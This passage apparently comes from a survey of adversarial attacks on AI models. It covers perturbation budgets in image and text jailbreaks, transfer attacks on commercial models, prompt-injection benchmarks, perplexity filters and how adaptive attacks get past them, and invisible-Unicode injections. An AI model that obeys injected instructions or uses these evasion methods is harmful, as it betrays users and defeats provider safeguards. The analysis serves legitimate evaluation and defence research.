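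Supervision gave better results than working alone on ten of the dark patterns, the same on four and worse on two. The paper reports an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks because it counts the ties as successes. Average avoidance across the 16 patterns rose from 72% to 85%. Each pattern's percentage is based on only about eleven people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Supervisors may have avoided many of the patterns because the agent did. When the researchers tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Supervisors avoided nearly all of the 11 but did much worse on the other five.

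| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected by default | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |

Supervisors often protected themselves without identifying the manipulation, by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They reported seeing no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the item the agent chose, and one said, "I did not even see other ones."

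A supervisor may therefore be unlikely to notice something an attacker plants elsewhere on the page, as long as the agent's behaviour looks normal. People may also overestimate their ability to spot attacks. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), 303 people worked with AI agents that had been made to deceive them. Three quarters felt confident of recognising AI risks, but only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Because the agent itself deceived the user, the study does not test whether people would notice an altered input.

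### Large changes that pass and small ones that don't

A change can be visible without arousing suspicion if it looks normal for its setting. Replacing a page's background can change most of its pixels by far more than 16/255, yet people looking for phishing pages caught those pages no more often than unaltered ones. An attacker limited to 8/255 could not make that change. If larger changes also work better on the model, attack success rates measured using only imperceptible changes understate what a real attacker could achieve.

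A plausible excuse can have the same effect. In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), researchers interviewed people live using a synthetic voice and said the interviewer was ill to explain why it sounded odd. Only 4 of 14 participants later said they had thought something was off, and 7 said the excuse had settled any concerns. Participants in four interviews without the excuse were more sceptical, though both samples are small. Some people also kept quiet out of politeness, so an attacker can't take silence as proof that nobody noticed.

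Small changes can also be easy to notice, and the typos are the best example. Changing a few letters is a far smaller change in L2 norm than replacing a background, yet it raised detection from about half to 85%. The L∞ norm would not separate the two, because a changed letter can turn white pixels black. The typos were noticeable because readers know how "Outlook" is spelt and don't need the original for comparison. People have few such standards for photographs, where a little grain could come from the camera. They have more for a logo or a document on a plain white background, so faint noise there might arouse suspicion.

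There is little evidence for that last step. The typo result comes from people who were looking for fakes, and most of the unprompted participants did not flag the squashed Netflix logo. None of these experiments tested whether the same faint noise makes people more suspicious on a clean document than on a cluttered photograph. A fixed ε could still rule out a new background that nobody would question and allow speckles on a white page that someone would question.

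### Perturbed inputs during normal use

A search found no user studies in which people encountered perturbed images while using an assistant for their own purposes, though one may exist. In the closest audio experiment, from *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), twenty volunteers asked a commercial AI phone to check the weather and plan a route while a loudspeaker played hidden commands over their speech. They did not know when a command would come or what form it would take. Each volunteer completed 30 trials, for a total of 600.

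Commands at frequencies people can't hear mostly went unnoticed, and the phone carried them out about 60% of the time. Distorted commands were effective but often caught people's attention. People might, for example, notice a voice giving commands in an unfamiliar dialect without understanding it. Noticing the voice would matter much more in a quiet kitchen, where any unexplained voice is strange, than in a café.

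These test conditions still differed considerably from ordinary use. The volunteers came from the researchers' laboratory, made the same request every time and reported anything odd they heard. After a few trials, they probably expected interference. The attack also added a separate sound to the room, so the results provide little evidence about whether people would notice changes to a recording that someone had altered within a noise limit before the user opened it.

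The studies of phishing pages and dark patterns are even less direct substitutes, because those attacks have to persuade a person to do something, so people read them and respond to their meaning. Pixel noise has no meaning to a person and only has to avoid attention, which could make it easier to miss than a bad logo. None of these experiments can show what share of users would notice a perturbation of 8/255, or notice it before the assistant acted.

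A direct test would give people a real task, such as asking an assistant about holiday photographs, and perturb only one or two of the pictures. Researchers would wait until the end to ask whether people had noticed anything unusual, to avoid prompting them. A second group with clean pictures would show how often people report oddities that aren't there. Recording what people blame when something goes wrong would also help. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attacker who posts perturbed pictures of pets and landscapes online, so that safety filters reject the requests of people who later use them. The paper assumes that the pictures look normal. Even a user who noticed some grain might blame the service for the rejection, which would further the attacker's aim of damaging trust in it.

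## How results on multimodal models change with the budget

Whether people notice a perturbation matters only if perturbations of that size work. The first results on aligned models suggested that very small perturbations do. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues had full access to four openly available vision-language models, two of them versions of MiniGPT-4, and got all four to produce toxic text in every attempt.

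| Model | Success | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |
| MiniGPT-4, instruction-tuned | 100% | 2.51 |
| MiniGPT-4, trained on human feedback | 100% | 2.71 |
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |

If these norms refer to images of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, the typical change was between 0.6 and 2.6 steps out of 255 per value. That would be hard to see in a photograph, but the researchers started from images of random pixels, which would have looked like coloured static both before and after the attack. They set no practical limit on the perturbation, saw no inherent reason to minimise it, and reported the distortions only to show how easy the attacks were.

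The average distortions are only a rough measure of how easy each model is to attack. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but LLaVA's average distortion is only three to five times smaller. The toxicity test was also lenient, because it counted any reply that contained the chosen word. In the paper's text experiments, the same rule counted a reply in which the model swore at the user and then said it was joking.

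### Planting a caption at 1/255

A malicious third party has more reason to keep the change small. With this attacker in mind, Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, limited the change to 1/255 or 4/255. They had full access to OpenFlamingo, an open model that captions pictures and answers questions about them, and tried to make it caption ordinary photographs with a message they had chosen. An attempt counted as a success only if the output contained the whole message.

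| Message to plant | Success at 1/255 | Success at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-word request to reset a password | 52% | 100% |
| Longer false claim about vaccine side effects | 4% | 84% |

Participants in Redgrave and Czajka's experiment almost always missed changes of 1/255. An honest user could therefore examine one of these pictures closely and see nothing wrong, though a caption asking for a password reset might still seem odd.

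Success depended on the message as well as the limit. At 1/255, the short request succeeded about 13 times as often as the longer claim. In a test on 100 images, making the search ten times as long also raised success at 1/255 from 56% to 83%. Schlarmann and Hein used the shorter search for their main results because they lacked the computing resources for the longer one, and they expected longer searches to do better. A low success rate at a small limit may therefore simply mean that the search ended too soon.

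Controlling more images also helped the attacker. Users can show OpenFlamingo a few example pictures before the one they want captioned. When the attacker altered four example pictures as well as the one to be captioned, success at 1/255 rose to 86% for the short request and 23% for the longer claim.

It was easier to make a model's caption wrong than to make the model produce a chosen caption. The researchers scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches those written by people. On one collection of photographs, an attack with a budget of 1/255 lowered the average score from 84 to just under 10. A budget of 4/255 lowered it to 1.7, below the 3.0 they got by shuffling the human captions among the pictures.

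### Jailbreaks between 4/255 and 32/255

A malicious user usually wants an answer to a harmful request instead. Li, Ren and Zhu (2026), in *Seeing No Evil*, tested attacks with this goal at seven limits on the open model LLaVA-1.5, again with full access. As a model writes an answer, a mechanism called attention gives more weight to some earlier parts of the conversation than to others. Their attack alters a picture so that the model attends less to its opening instructions and more to the picture. They designed each picture to work with many requests and averaged the results over four standard sets. Another model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether the answers were unsafe.

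| L∞ limit | Average success |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 57.3% |
| 8/255 | 59.0% |
| 12/255 | 62.8% |
| 16/255 | 72.9% |
| 20/255 | 64.9% |
| 24/255 | 67.1% |
| 32/255 | 81.9% |

Success rises overall but drops by eight points between 16/255 and 20/255. As with the dip in the WhisperInject results, this can't mean that the model is safer at the larger limit. Li and colleagues suggest that the jump between 24/255 and 32/255 is a "phase transition", but chance is a simpler explanation. Elsewhere, the paper reports 72.7% in one table and 80.9% in another for what appear to be the same settings at 32/255. That gap is almost as large as the one between 16/255 and 32/255. The attack uses one image for every request, so a lucky or unlucky search for that image would shift the whole average.

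The figures support a general upward trend but not an exact ranking of neighbouring limits. They also include no row for an unaltered picture, so they don't show how many of these requests LLaVA-1.5 would have answered without the attack. That matters because some models, when given a blank image, answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

The choice of attack affected success rates about as much as the limit did. Li and colleagues report that their attack succeeded 72.9% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 at 16/255, compared with 57.9% for the attack that Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023. The images from both attacks had the same average PSNR, 28.2 dB. On Qwen-VL, another open model, the newer attack succeeded on 66.5% of one set of requests at 16/255, while the older one succeeded on 55.6% at 32/255.

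### Models the attacker can't inspect

An attacker rarely has full access to a commercial model, so they usually have to rely on a transfer attack. Zhao and colleagues measured how well their attack, M-Attack-V2, transfers at three perturbation limits. They built the perturbations on openly available image encoders, the components that convert a picture into a form a language model can use. The goal was to make the target model describe a different picture chosen by the attacker, and a judge model decided whether the description was close enough. The target did not have to produce anything harmful.

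| Target model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

The limit matters much more here than in the jailbreaks with full access. Raising it from 4/255 to 16/255 multiplied the success rate on GPT-6 Astra by five but increased the jailbreak rate on LLaVA-1.5 only from 57% to 73%. Dong and colleagues had found a similar contrast in image classifiers, where a larger ε kept helping against unseen models but soon stopped helping an attacker with full access.

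These percentages come from 100 pairs of pictures and are imprecise. In the paper's main experiment, also at 16/255, success was 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 76% on GPT-6 Luna, compared with the 68% and 58% above. Luna's 18-point difference between these two experiments at the same limit is twice the difference between its results at 8/255 and 16/255. With 1,000 pairs, success was 53% on Astra and 61% on Luna.

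Transfer attacks have improved greatly since 2023. Zhao and colleagues also tested AttackVLM, which a different team published that year, on six current commercial models at 16/255. It succeeded at most 5% of the time on each model, while M-Attack, the direct predecessor of M-Attack-V2, succeeded between 24% and 95% of the time. On all three GPT-6 models, M-Attack-V2 succeeded more often at 8/255 than M-Attack did at 16/255. Adding two more models to those used to build the perturbation raised M-Attack-V2's success rate on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 percentage points at the same limit.

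The target models have also changed, some becoming more resistant and others less. At 16/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded at least 96% of the time on GPT-5 and far less often on the GPT-6 models, but its success rate rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. These comparisons are approximate because different judge models scored the older and newer systems.

Li and colleagues found that jailbreaks transferred less well. They made adversarial images using Qwen-VL, with a budget of 32/255, and tested them on three commercial models from 2024. On requests from one standard set, the attack succeeded 88% of the time against Qwen-VL, in a sample of 50, but only 18.5% of the time against GPT-4o. Across four sets, success averaged 17.0% on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5. The paper's main text gives higher averages, including 52.0% for GPT-4o, but only the lower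 ones match its detailed results.

### What counts as success

The attacker's goal can make a large difference to success rates on GPT-4o. M-Attack-V2 got the model to misdescribe pictures 99% of the time at 16/255, while the jailbreak worked on 17% of requests at 32/255. Because these were different attacks, the goal may not explain the whole gap. A cleaner comparison keeps the altered pictures the same and changes only the definition of success.

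In their VisInject study, Liu and Lao tested four small open models with seven target phrases and seven pictures at 16/255. They collected 6,615 pairs of answers to harmless questions, with one answer in each pair about the clean picture and the other about the altered picture. They scored separately whether the answer had changed and whether it contained what the attacker wanted. Zhao and colleagues also scored their attack in two ways, by the judge's overall verdict and by whether a description included every keyword that people had assigned to the target picture.

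| Study | Target | Access to target | What counted as success | Limit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and Hein | OpenFlamingo | Full | Exact short phrase | 4/255 | 100% |
| Liu and Lao | Four small open models | Full | Noticeably different wording | 16/255 | 66.4% |
| Liu and Lao | Same models | Same | Anything related to the target phrase | 16/255 | 0.756% |
| Liu and Lao | Same models | Same | Exact or nearly exact phrase | 16/255 | 0.030% |
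| Li and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | Full | Unsafe answer | 16/255 | 72.9% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | None | Harmful answer | 32/255 | 17.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Grok 4.7 | None | Description close to the target picture | 16/255 | 100% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Grok 4.7 | None | Description with every keyword | 16/255 | 50% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | None | Description close to the target picture | 16/255 | 68% |
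| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | None | Description with every keyword | 16/255 | 21% |

In VisInject, the same answers give a success rate of 66.4% or almost zero, depending on how success is defined. The higher figure is the share of answers that changed at all, averaged over four models. Three of them changed their answers nearly every time, while BLIP-2 did not change its answer in any of 2,205 comparisons. Many of the changes were minor, and a judge model considered only 46.6% of the answers substantially or completely different.

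Schlarmann and Hein made a model output a chosen short phrase every time with perturbations within 4/255. Liu and Lao found that perturbations within 16/255 can disrupt a small model's answers, but their conclusion that such perturbations can hardly ever make it output a chosen phrase is too broad. Schlarmann and Hein adjusted each photograph directly against the model they were testing. Liu and Lao instead made a reusable image for each phrase, designed to work with 60 different questions, and then used a general-purpose network to turn that image into a faint perturbation that they could add to any photograph.

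Much of the message was lost in that second step. In one case, the attacker wanted the model to ask for the user's card number, but the model described a bill as containing an account number. The 0.030% therefore shows how poorly this reusable attack delivers exact phrases, and is only weak evidence about how safe the models are at 16/255.

The type of picture may also matter. Of the 50 answers with any related content, 13 came from a scanned bill and 11 from a screenshot of code, both images where an account number or a web address would fit in. But a screenshot of a chat produced none, and 50 cases are too few to be sure of the pattern. If it holds, agents that read documents and screens would be at greater risk than people asking about holiday photographs. Liu and Lao also tried their strongest example once on GPT-4o, which mentioned distortion in the image and transcribed the code correctly.

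### Attacks that a pixel limit doesn't describe

Some attacks change only part of the image. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) altered 7 of an image's 577 patches, about 1.2%, and made captioning models produce the attacker's chosen caption 94% to 96% of the time. This budget limits how much of the image changes but not how strongly each patch may change, so it has no equivalent in ε.

Other attackers write their instructions where the model will read them. *VPI-Bench* contains 306 imitation web pages for shopping, travel, news, messaging and email. Each page includes a visible instruction from the attacker in a pop-up, chat message or email. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model. The table shows how often four of the eight agents tested completed the attacker's task. Some agents could use only a browser, while others controlled a whole computer.

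| Agent | Shopping | Travel | News | Messaging | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser | 100% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whole computer | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whole computer | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |

Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages don't describe current agents, but they show how much attack success can vary when every instruction is fully visible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the attacker's task on every shopping page in the browser setup but on fewer than a third in the whole-computer setup. Anthropic had built defences against injected instructions into the second setup, but the setups also used different test cases, so the defences may not explain the entire gap.

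The user's request also had a large effect. On the email pages, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task 96.7% of the time when the user asked it to reply to messages, but 16.7% of the time when the user asked for a summary, presumably because an instruction to send something fits better with writing replies.

The browser agents could also read the instructions in the page's code, so their results don't isolate the effect of the image. This makes little difference to an attacker, who can use plain words if nobody is supervising the agent, and so needs neither access to a similar model nor a long search for the right pixels.

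### Defences and the limit they were tested at

The choice of limit can decide which defence appears best. Redgrave and Czajka compared training methods on CIFAR-10, the dataset of small photographs that Mądry and colleagues had used. With standard adversarial training, a wide network correctly classified 83.9% of clean images but only 45.5% of those altered by up to 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka's own method performed better at 1/255 but worse at 8/255.

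Which result matters more depends on the attacker. If every picture has to get past an attentive person, the results at 1/255 arguably deserve more weight, since participants in the study flagged most of the pictures at 8/255. A malicious user faces no such check and can make the largest change the system accepts, so the results at 8/255 and above are more relevant. These networks only classify images, so their accuracy doesn't predict how often an aligned model would obey a harmful request. But rankings of defences for aligned models could reverse in the same way.

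Researchers have applied similar training to the image encoders inside vision-language models. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* compares several encoders in LLaVA against attacks that try to make the model output a caption the attacker chose. The attacks almost always succeeded with the original encoder. FARE-4, a replacement encoder trained against perturbations of up to 4/255, gave partial protection at the smaller limits, but most attacks succeeded at 8/255.

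FARE-4 would have looked considerably better if the paper had tested it only up to the limit used in its training. The paper's own training methods still suppressed the attacks at 8/255 and kept captions accurate. But the paper did not test them above 8/255, so it is unclear whether this protection would hold at 16/255, the limit that many attacks on these models use.

BLIP-2's immunity in the VisInject experiment probably owes more to how Liu and Lao built their attack than to the model's Q-Former, a component that compresses each picture into 32 tokens before the language model receives it. Liu and Lao suggest that the Q-Former may filter out perturbations, though they also consider other causes, such as the shrinking of the image or a loss of signal in their own method. But MiniGPT-4 also has a Q-Former, and Carlini and colleagues succeeded against it every time, while Qi and colleagues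 jailbroke it within a budget of 16/255. A Q-Former is therefore unlikely to protect a model from an attacker who targets it directly.

Ordinary image processing can affect attack success more than the limit does. Re-saving Li and colleagues' pictures as JPEGs at quality 90 cut jailbreak success on Qwen-VL from 92% to 6%. M-Attack-V2 lost much less even at quality 75, which compresses more. Its success fell from 99% to 97% on GPT-4o and from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5. Zhao and colleagues also used an image generator to clean the pictures. Its stronger setting reduced success to 6–8% on three commercial models, but they note that this comes close to generating a new image. An attacker who expected such processing could try to design pictures that survive it.

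Another defence changes the model rather than the picture. Li and colleagues made Qwen-VL give more weight to its opening instructions while it answered. In a test of 50 requests at a budget of 32/255, the strongest setting cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 26%, but it also shortened the model's answers. An intermediate setting reduced the success rate only to 84%.

### Conclusions that hold at other limits

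Every image within 4/255 of its original is also within 16/255. Write S(ε) for the success rate of the best possible attack on a given model, with the same goal and access, and Ŝ(ε) for the rate that researchers measure. If ε₁ is smaller than ε₂, then, apart from sampling error,

Ŝ(ε₁) ≤ S(ε₁) ≤ S(ε₂)

An attack that succeeds at a small limit is also allowed at any larger limit. Schlarmann and Hein's results at 1/255 and 4/255 therefore show that an attacker with full access to the model can make OpenFlamingo repeat a chosen phrase, whether the proper budget is 8/255 or 16/255.

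Low success rates don't carry over in this way. A failed attack puts no upper bound on S(ε), even at the limit tested, because a better method or a longer search might succeed. Only a mathematical guarantee sets such a bound, and only up to the limit it covers. Zhao and colleagues report that all the transfer attacks they tested were weak on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at 4/255. That result describes current attacks and doesn't show that the models would resist larger changes.

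How models compare can also depend on the budget. Of the five models in M-Attack-V2's budget test, GPT-6 Astra was the hardest to fool at 4/255, but at 16/255 the attack succeeded on it more often than on the other two GPT-6 models. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, which is another reason not to rank the models by a single figure.

When the attacker is a malicious user, the relevant success rate is the one with no perceptual limit. The 100% that Carlini and colleagues report is close to that rate for the open models they attacked.

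## Text attacks limited by filters and length

A malicious user typing a request has nobody to hide it from, but a program may check it before the model answers. *Broken-Token* (2025) reviews some filters that use a language model to judge what the user is requesting, and others that only measure perplexity, because automated attacks often produce gibberish. A perplexity filter gives the attacker a budget even if no person reads the prompt, because the filter's threshold limits how strange the text can be.

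### A limit on improbable text

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, turned such a filter into a threat model so that researchers could compare jailbreaks under the same limit. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and code. The probability of token b after token a is then

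P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

They add one to every pair's count, so that a pair missing from the collection gets a tiny probability instead of zero. For a window of eight tokens, w₁ to w₈, which contains seven pairs,

perplexity = (1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇))^(1/7)

Suppose a shorter window has two pairs, with probabilities of 1/100 and 1/400. The exponent is 1/2, and the perplexity is √(100 × 400) = 200, the same as if each token were one of 200 equally likely choices.

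The filter slides the eight-token window along the prompt and rejects it if any window scores above 38,276. A single score for the whole prompt would be easier to evade because, as *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) points out, a long instruction can dilute the effect of a short odd passage. Averaging SNR over a long recording can likewise hide a burst of noise.

Boreiko and colleagues chose a perplexity limit of 38,276 because it admits 99.9% of windows of natural text. This limit is lenient. Their vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token an equal chance would assign any text a perplexity of 32,000, which is below the limit. The filter can also pass a window that contains a very improbable pair. If six pairs in a window each have a probability of one in a thousand and the seventh has a probability of one in a billion, the perplexity is about 7,200, and the window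 passes. If two of the seven pairs are that rare, the perplexity rises to about 52,000, and the filter rejects the prompt.

Earlier filters usually computed perplexity with a large language model, which scores each token based on all the tokens before it. Boreiko and colleagues preferred to count token pairs because the counts give the same limit for every target model, need only a table lookup and show which pairs caused a rejection. Counting longer sequences made the filter worse at separating attacks from natural text, because most long sequences never occur in the collection.

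### Attacks before and after adapting to the filter

The team tested five attacks on ten openly available models, using 300 harmful requests and a system prompt that told each model to be safe. GCG and PRS search for a string to add to the request, without regard to how it reads. PRS also places the request inside a handwritten template. AutoDAN and BEAST try to keep their added text fluent, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the whole request.

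| Attack | No filter | Same attack, filter added | Attack adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

These are average success rates over the ten models. (For GCG with the filter added, the paper prints 0.09, which is the sum of the ten results; their mean is 0.009.)

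The first two columns of results show that the filter stops PRS completely when the search for prompts isn't constrained to avoid rare pairs. When Boreiko and colleagues restricted each attack to text that the filter accepts, PRS and GCG recovered most of their success. Evidently many different strings can jailbreak these models, and enough of them pass the filter. Adapting to the filter reduced PRS's success rate from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B but only from 97% to 96% on the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

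The adapted strings are still nonsense. On Llama 2 7B, adapting PRS lowered its median perplexity from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the limit, much as some image attacks use nearly all of their ε. The paper's example is a jumble of mostly English words that any reader would find odd. Boreiko and colleagues had people judge the models' answers but not the prompts, so meeting their limit shows that a program will accept a prompt, not that a person would.

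Researchers have often tested filters against attacks not adapted to evade them. *LatentBreak* (2025) used a ten-token window and found that the success rates of several attacks based on added strings dropped to almost zero, while its own fluent attack kept much of its success. Fluency gave no such advantage in the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues, where adapted PRS succeeded four times as often as the best attack designed for fluency. Other defences have the same problem. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported failure rates near zero.

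Fluent attacks don't need to adapt to get past a perplexity filter. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity detector on more than 3,000 records of fluent attacks, and it flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, including the 346 that had jailbroken the model. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), PAIR succeeded on 57% of requests with or without a perplexity filter. Filters that judge meaning did better. Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, cut PAIR's success to 32% when it checked prompts and 24% when it checked answers, and the paper's own filter for answers cut it to 3%.

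Those lower figures may overstate how well the filters work, for the same reason as the 0% for PRS. The researchers applied the filters to prompts and answers that PAIR had already produced, so PAIR could not work around them. It remains unclear how well the filters would withstand an attacker who knew about them.

### What a stricter limit would cost

A provider could lower the threshold to admit 95% of natural text instead of 99.9%. With that limit, PRS struggled to exceed 25% success on Llama 2 7B in a test on 50 requests. That is a large improvement for this model, but it may not carry over to others. Boreiko and colleagues tried prompts made on Llama 2 7B against larger models, including several versions of GPT, and success stayed high on most of them, even for prompts made under the stricter limits.

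However, the filter also rejects more ordinary requests. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) sets its thresholds at the 90th percentile of 5,000 messages from real chatbot users, so its filter rejects one harmless request in ten. These thresholds range from 245 to 536 and can't be compared with 38,276, because they are based on a language model's perplexity over the whole prompt. The paper's attack averages between 44 and 105 on the same measure, so even a filter that rejects this many harmless requests does little against it.

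The 99.9% figure also depends on what people write. Boreiko and colleagues confirmed it on English instructions that average about 30 tokens. A document of 10,000 tokens contains almost 10,000 windows, so if one natural window in a thousand exceeds the limit, about ten in that document would. A provider therefore could not apply the rule unchanged to an agent that reads long files.

Other languages are a more immediate problem. The team translated its harmful requests and measured how many the filter rejected merely for their wording. It rejected one of the 300 in English, but 26% in Spanish, 29% in German, 38% in French, 69% in Finnish, and none in Chinese or Korean. The researchers call the rates relatively low for most languages with simple word forms. German speakers would probably still find 29% too high, though a broader collection of text should reduce these rejections.

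### Adding computation to the budget

Perplexity limits what the attacker may submit. Boreiko and colleagues also record how much computation the attacker spends finding it, in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network. For each pass of text through a model, they estimate

operations ≈ 2 × (parameters in the model) × (tokens processed)

A 7-billion-parameter model that processes 1,000 tokens therefore uses about 14 trillion operations. Gradient-based attacks such as GCG also need a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The total includes the operations used by any other model that helps write or judge the prompts.

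Counting operations can distinguish defences that look equally good. The team adapted PRS to two kinds of perplexity filter on Llama 2 7B and tested it on 50 requests.

| Filter | Success | Median operations per attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Pair counts | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Llama 2's own perplexity | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |

Both filters let through the same share of attacks, but using Llama 2's own perplexity made the attack take more than four times as much computation, since the attacker had to run the model to check each candidate. Boreiko and colleagues see this as a disadvantage because researchers with limited computing power might stop searching early and report that the model is robust without enough evidence.

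Ehghaghi and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of cost. They compare jailbreaking to breaking a code, where a defence is good enough if an attack costs more than it is worth, and argue that defenders should aim to raise that cost. The two positions are compatible if the cost is high enough to matter to a real attacker, but for the attacks in the table it is too low. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, a rate that one data-centre chip can sustain, the attack that needs the most computation takes about 40 minutes.

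Ehghaghi and colleagues also show why a limit on the number of attempts is a poor substitute. They gave three attacks ten attempts each on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and measured the computation each one needed to succeed on half the requests. GCG needed 400 trillion operations, PAIR 39 trillion and a set of ready-made templates 23 trillion. GCG was also the least successful of the three. Compared with the smallest Qwen2.5 model, this one required 20 times as much computation for GCG but only 2.8 times as much for the templates, so the larger model gave little protection against the templates.

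Computation is an incomplete measure of effort, however. Someone who copies a working jailbreak from a website uses no computation. PRS and AutoDAN start from prompts people had already written, and the computation totals exclude the work of writing them. Boreiko and colleagues reply that developers are likely to patch well-known templates, which limits how long they stay useful.

### Length limits and solutions known to exist

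Other text attacks are limited in length. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested two existing methods with a limit of 30 altered tokens. The better one made Vicuna, an aligned chatbot, produce toxic text in only 8% of attempts, compared with 84% for GPT-2, which had no alignment training. The low rate could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were too weak to expose its faults.

To find out how weak the attacks were, the researchers tested them on problems with known solutions. They put huge numbers of short token sequences in front of a piece of Wikipedia text, looking for one that made GPT-2 continue in an unusual way. After "Barack", for example, the model almost always writes "Obama", but it might write a closing bracket if the preceding words are "The first name [". The attack then had to find any sequence that produced the same rare continuation. Because brute force had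 already found one, a failure meant that the attack was inadequate.

| Tokens the attack could use | Solved by ARCA | Solved by GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Even with ten times as many tokens as it needed, the better attack missed 69% of the solutions. Researchers can rarely measure how far an attack falls short of the best possible one, but here they could, and the gap was large. The 8% success rate on Vicuna was therefore almost no evidence that the model was safe against attacks limited to 30 tokens. The test problems involved harmless continuations and a different model, so they didn't show that Vicuna was unsafe either, and Carlini and colleagues could only conjecture that a better attack would succeed.

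Later attacks proved them right. Carlini, his co-author Nasr and others published GCG later in 2023. In tests by Boreiko and colleagues, GCG added a string of 20 tokens, well within the earlier limit, and jailbroke a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna on 70% of requests. PRS reached 98%, though its template makes the prompt much longer. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 98% for GCG and 100% for PRS on a different set of requests.

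These attackers wanted answers to harmful requests, whereas Carlini and colleagues wanted particular toxic words, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from the 2023 experiment. But they leave little doubt that the low success rate in that experiment came from weak attacks. Developers can still easily make the same mistake with stronger tools. On Llama 2 7B without a filter, GCG succeeded on 36% of requests and PRS on 82%, so a developer who tested only with GCG would have badly underestimated the risk.

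### A large change that nobody can see

A limit on length also doesn't measure how much of a change a reader can see. Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters in the world's writing systems, includes characters that display nothing when they follow an ordinary letter, but a language model still receives them as tokens. Gao and colleagues used an automated search to choose sequences of these characters and appended them to 50 harmful requests. Each request looked the same on screen, but the model received roughly 3,000 additional tokens, about a hundred times the limit in the 2023 test.

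| Model | Request alone | Random invisible characters | Characters chosen by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 28% | 100% |

This perturbation is perfect by the standard of image research, because the displayed text is identical to the original. But it does little to hide a jailbreak from a person, who can still read the harmful request.

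Invisible text is more useful to a malicious third party, because an honest user may read the third party's material before passing it to a model. Gao and colleagues also tested prompt injection, and all four models carried out the attacker's task every time. In their example, however, the attacker's instruction is visible, so a user who read the whole text would see an order to ignore previous instructions. The invisible characters only make the model more likely to follow that order.

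In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic a trivia question with a hidden instruction to give a different answer. The instruction was in a code made of invisible characters, so the models had to decode it before they could follow it. Without a tool for running programs or any hint that a message was present, they followed it at most 1.1% of the time. With the tool alone, they followed it 0% to 11% of the time. Compliance reached 98% to 100% in the worst cases, but only when the models had the tool and the prompt also described the code.

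Graves acknowledges that an attacker who controls only a web page or an email usually can't supply that hint. His results therefore suggest a small risk for ordinary documents and a larger one for systems in which outsiders can also write tool descriptions. The high success rates of Gao and colleagues are compatible with these results, because their characters carried no message to decode and came from a search against each model. Attackers who hide text on real web pages can use simpler methods.

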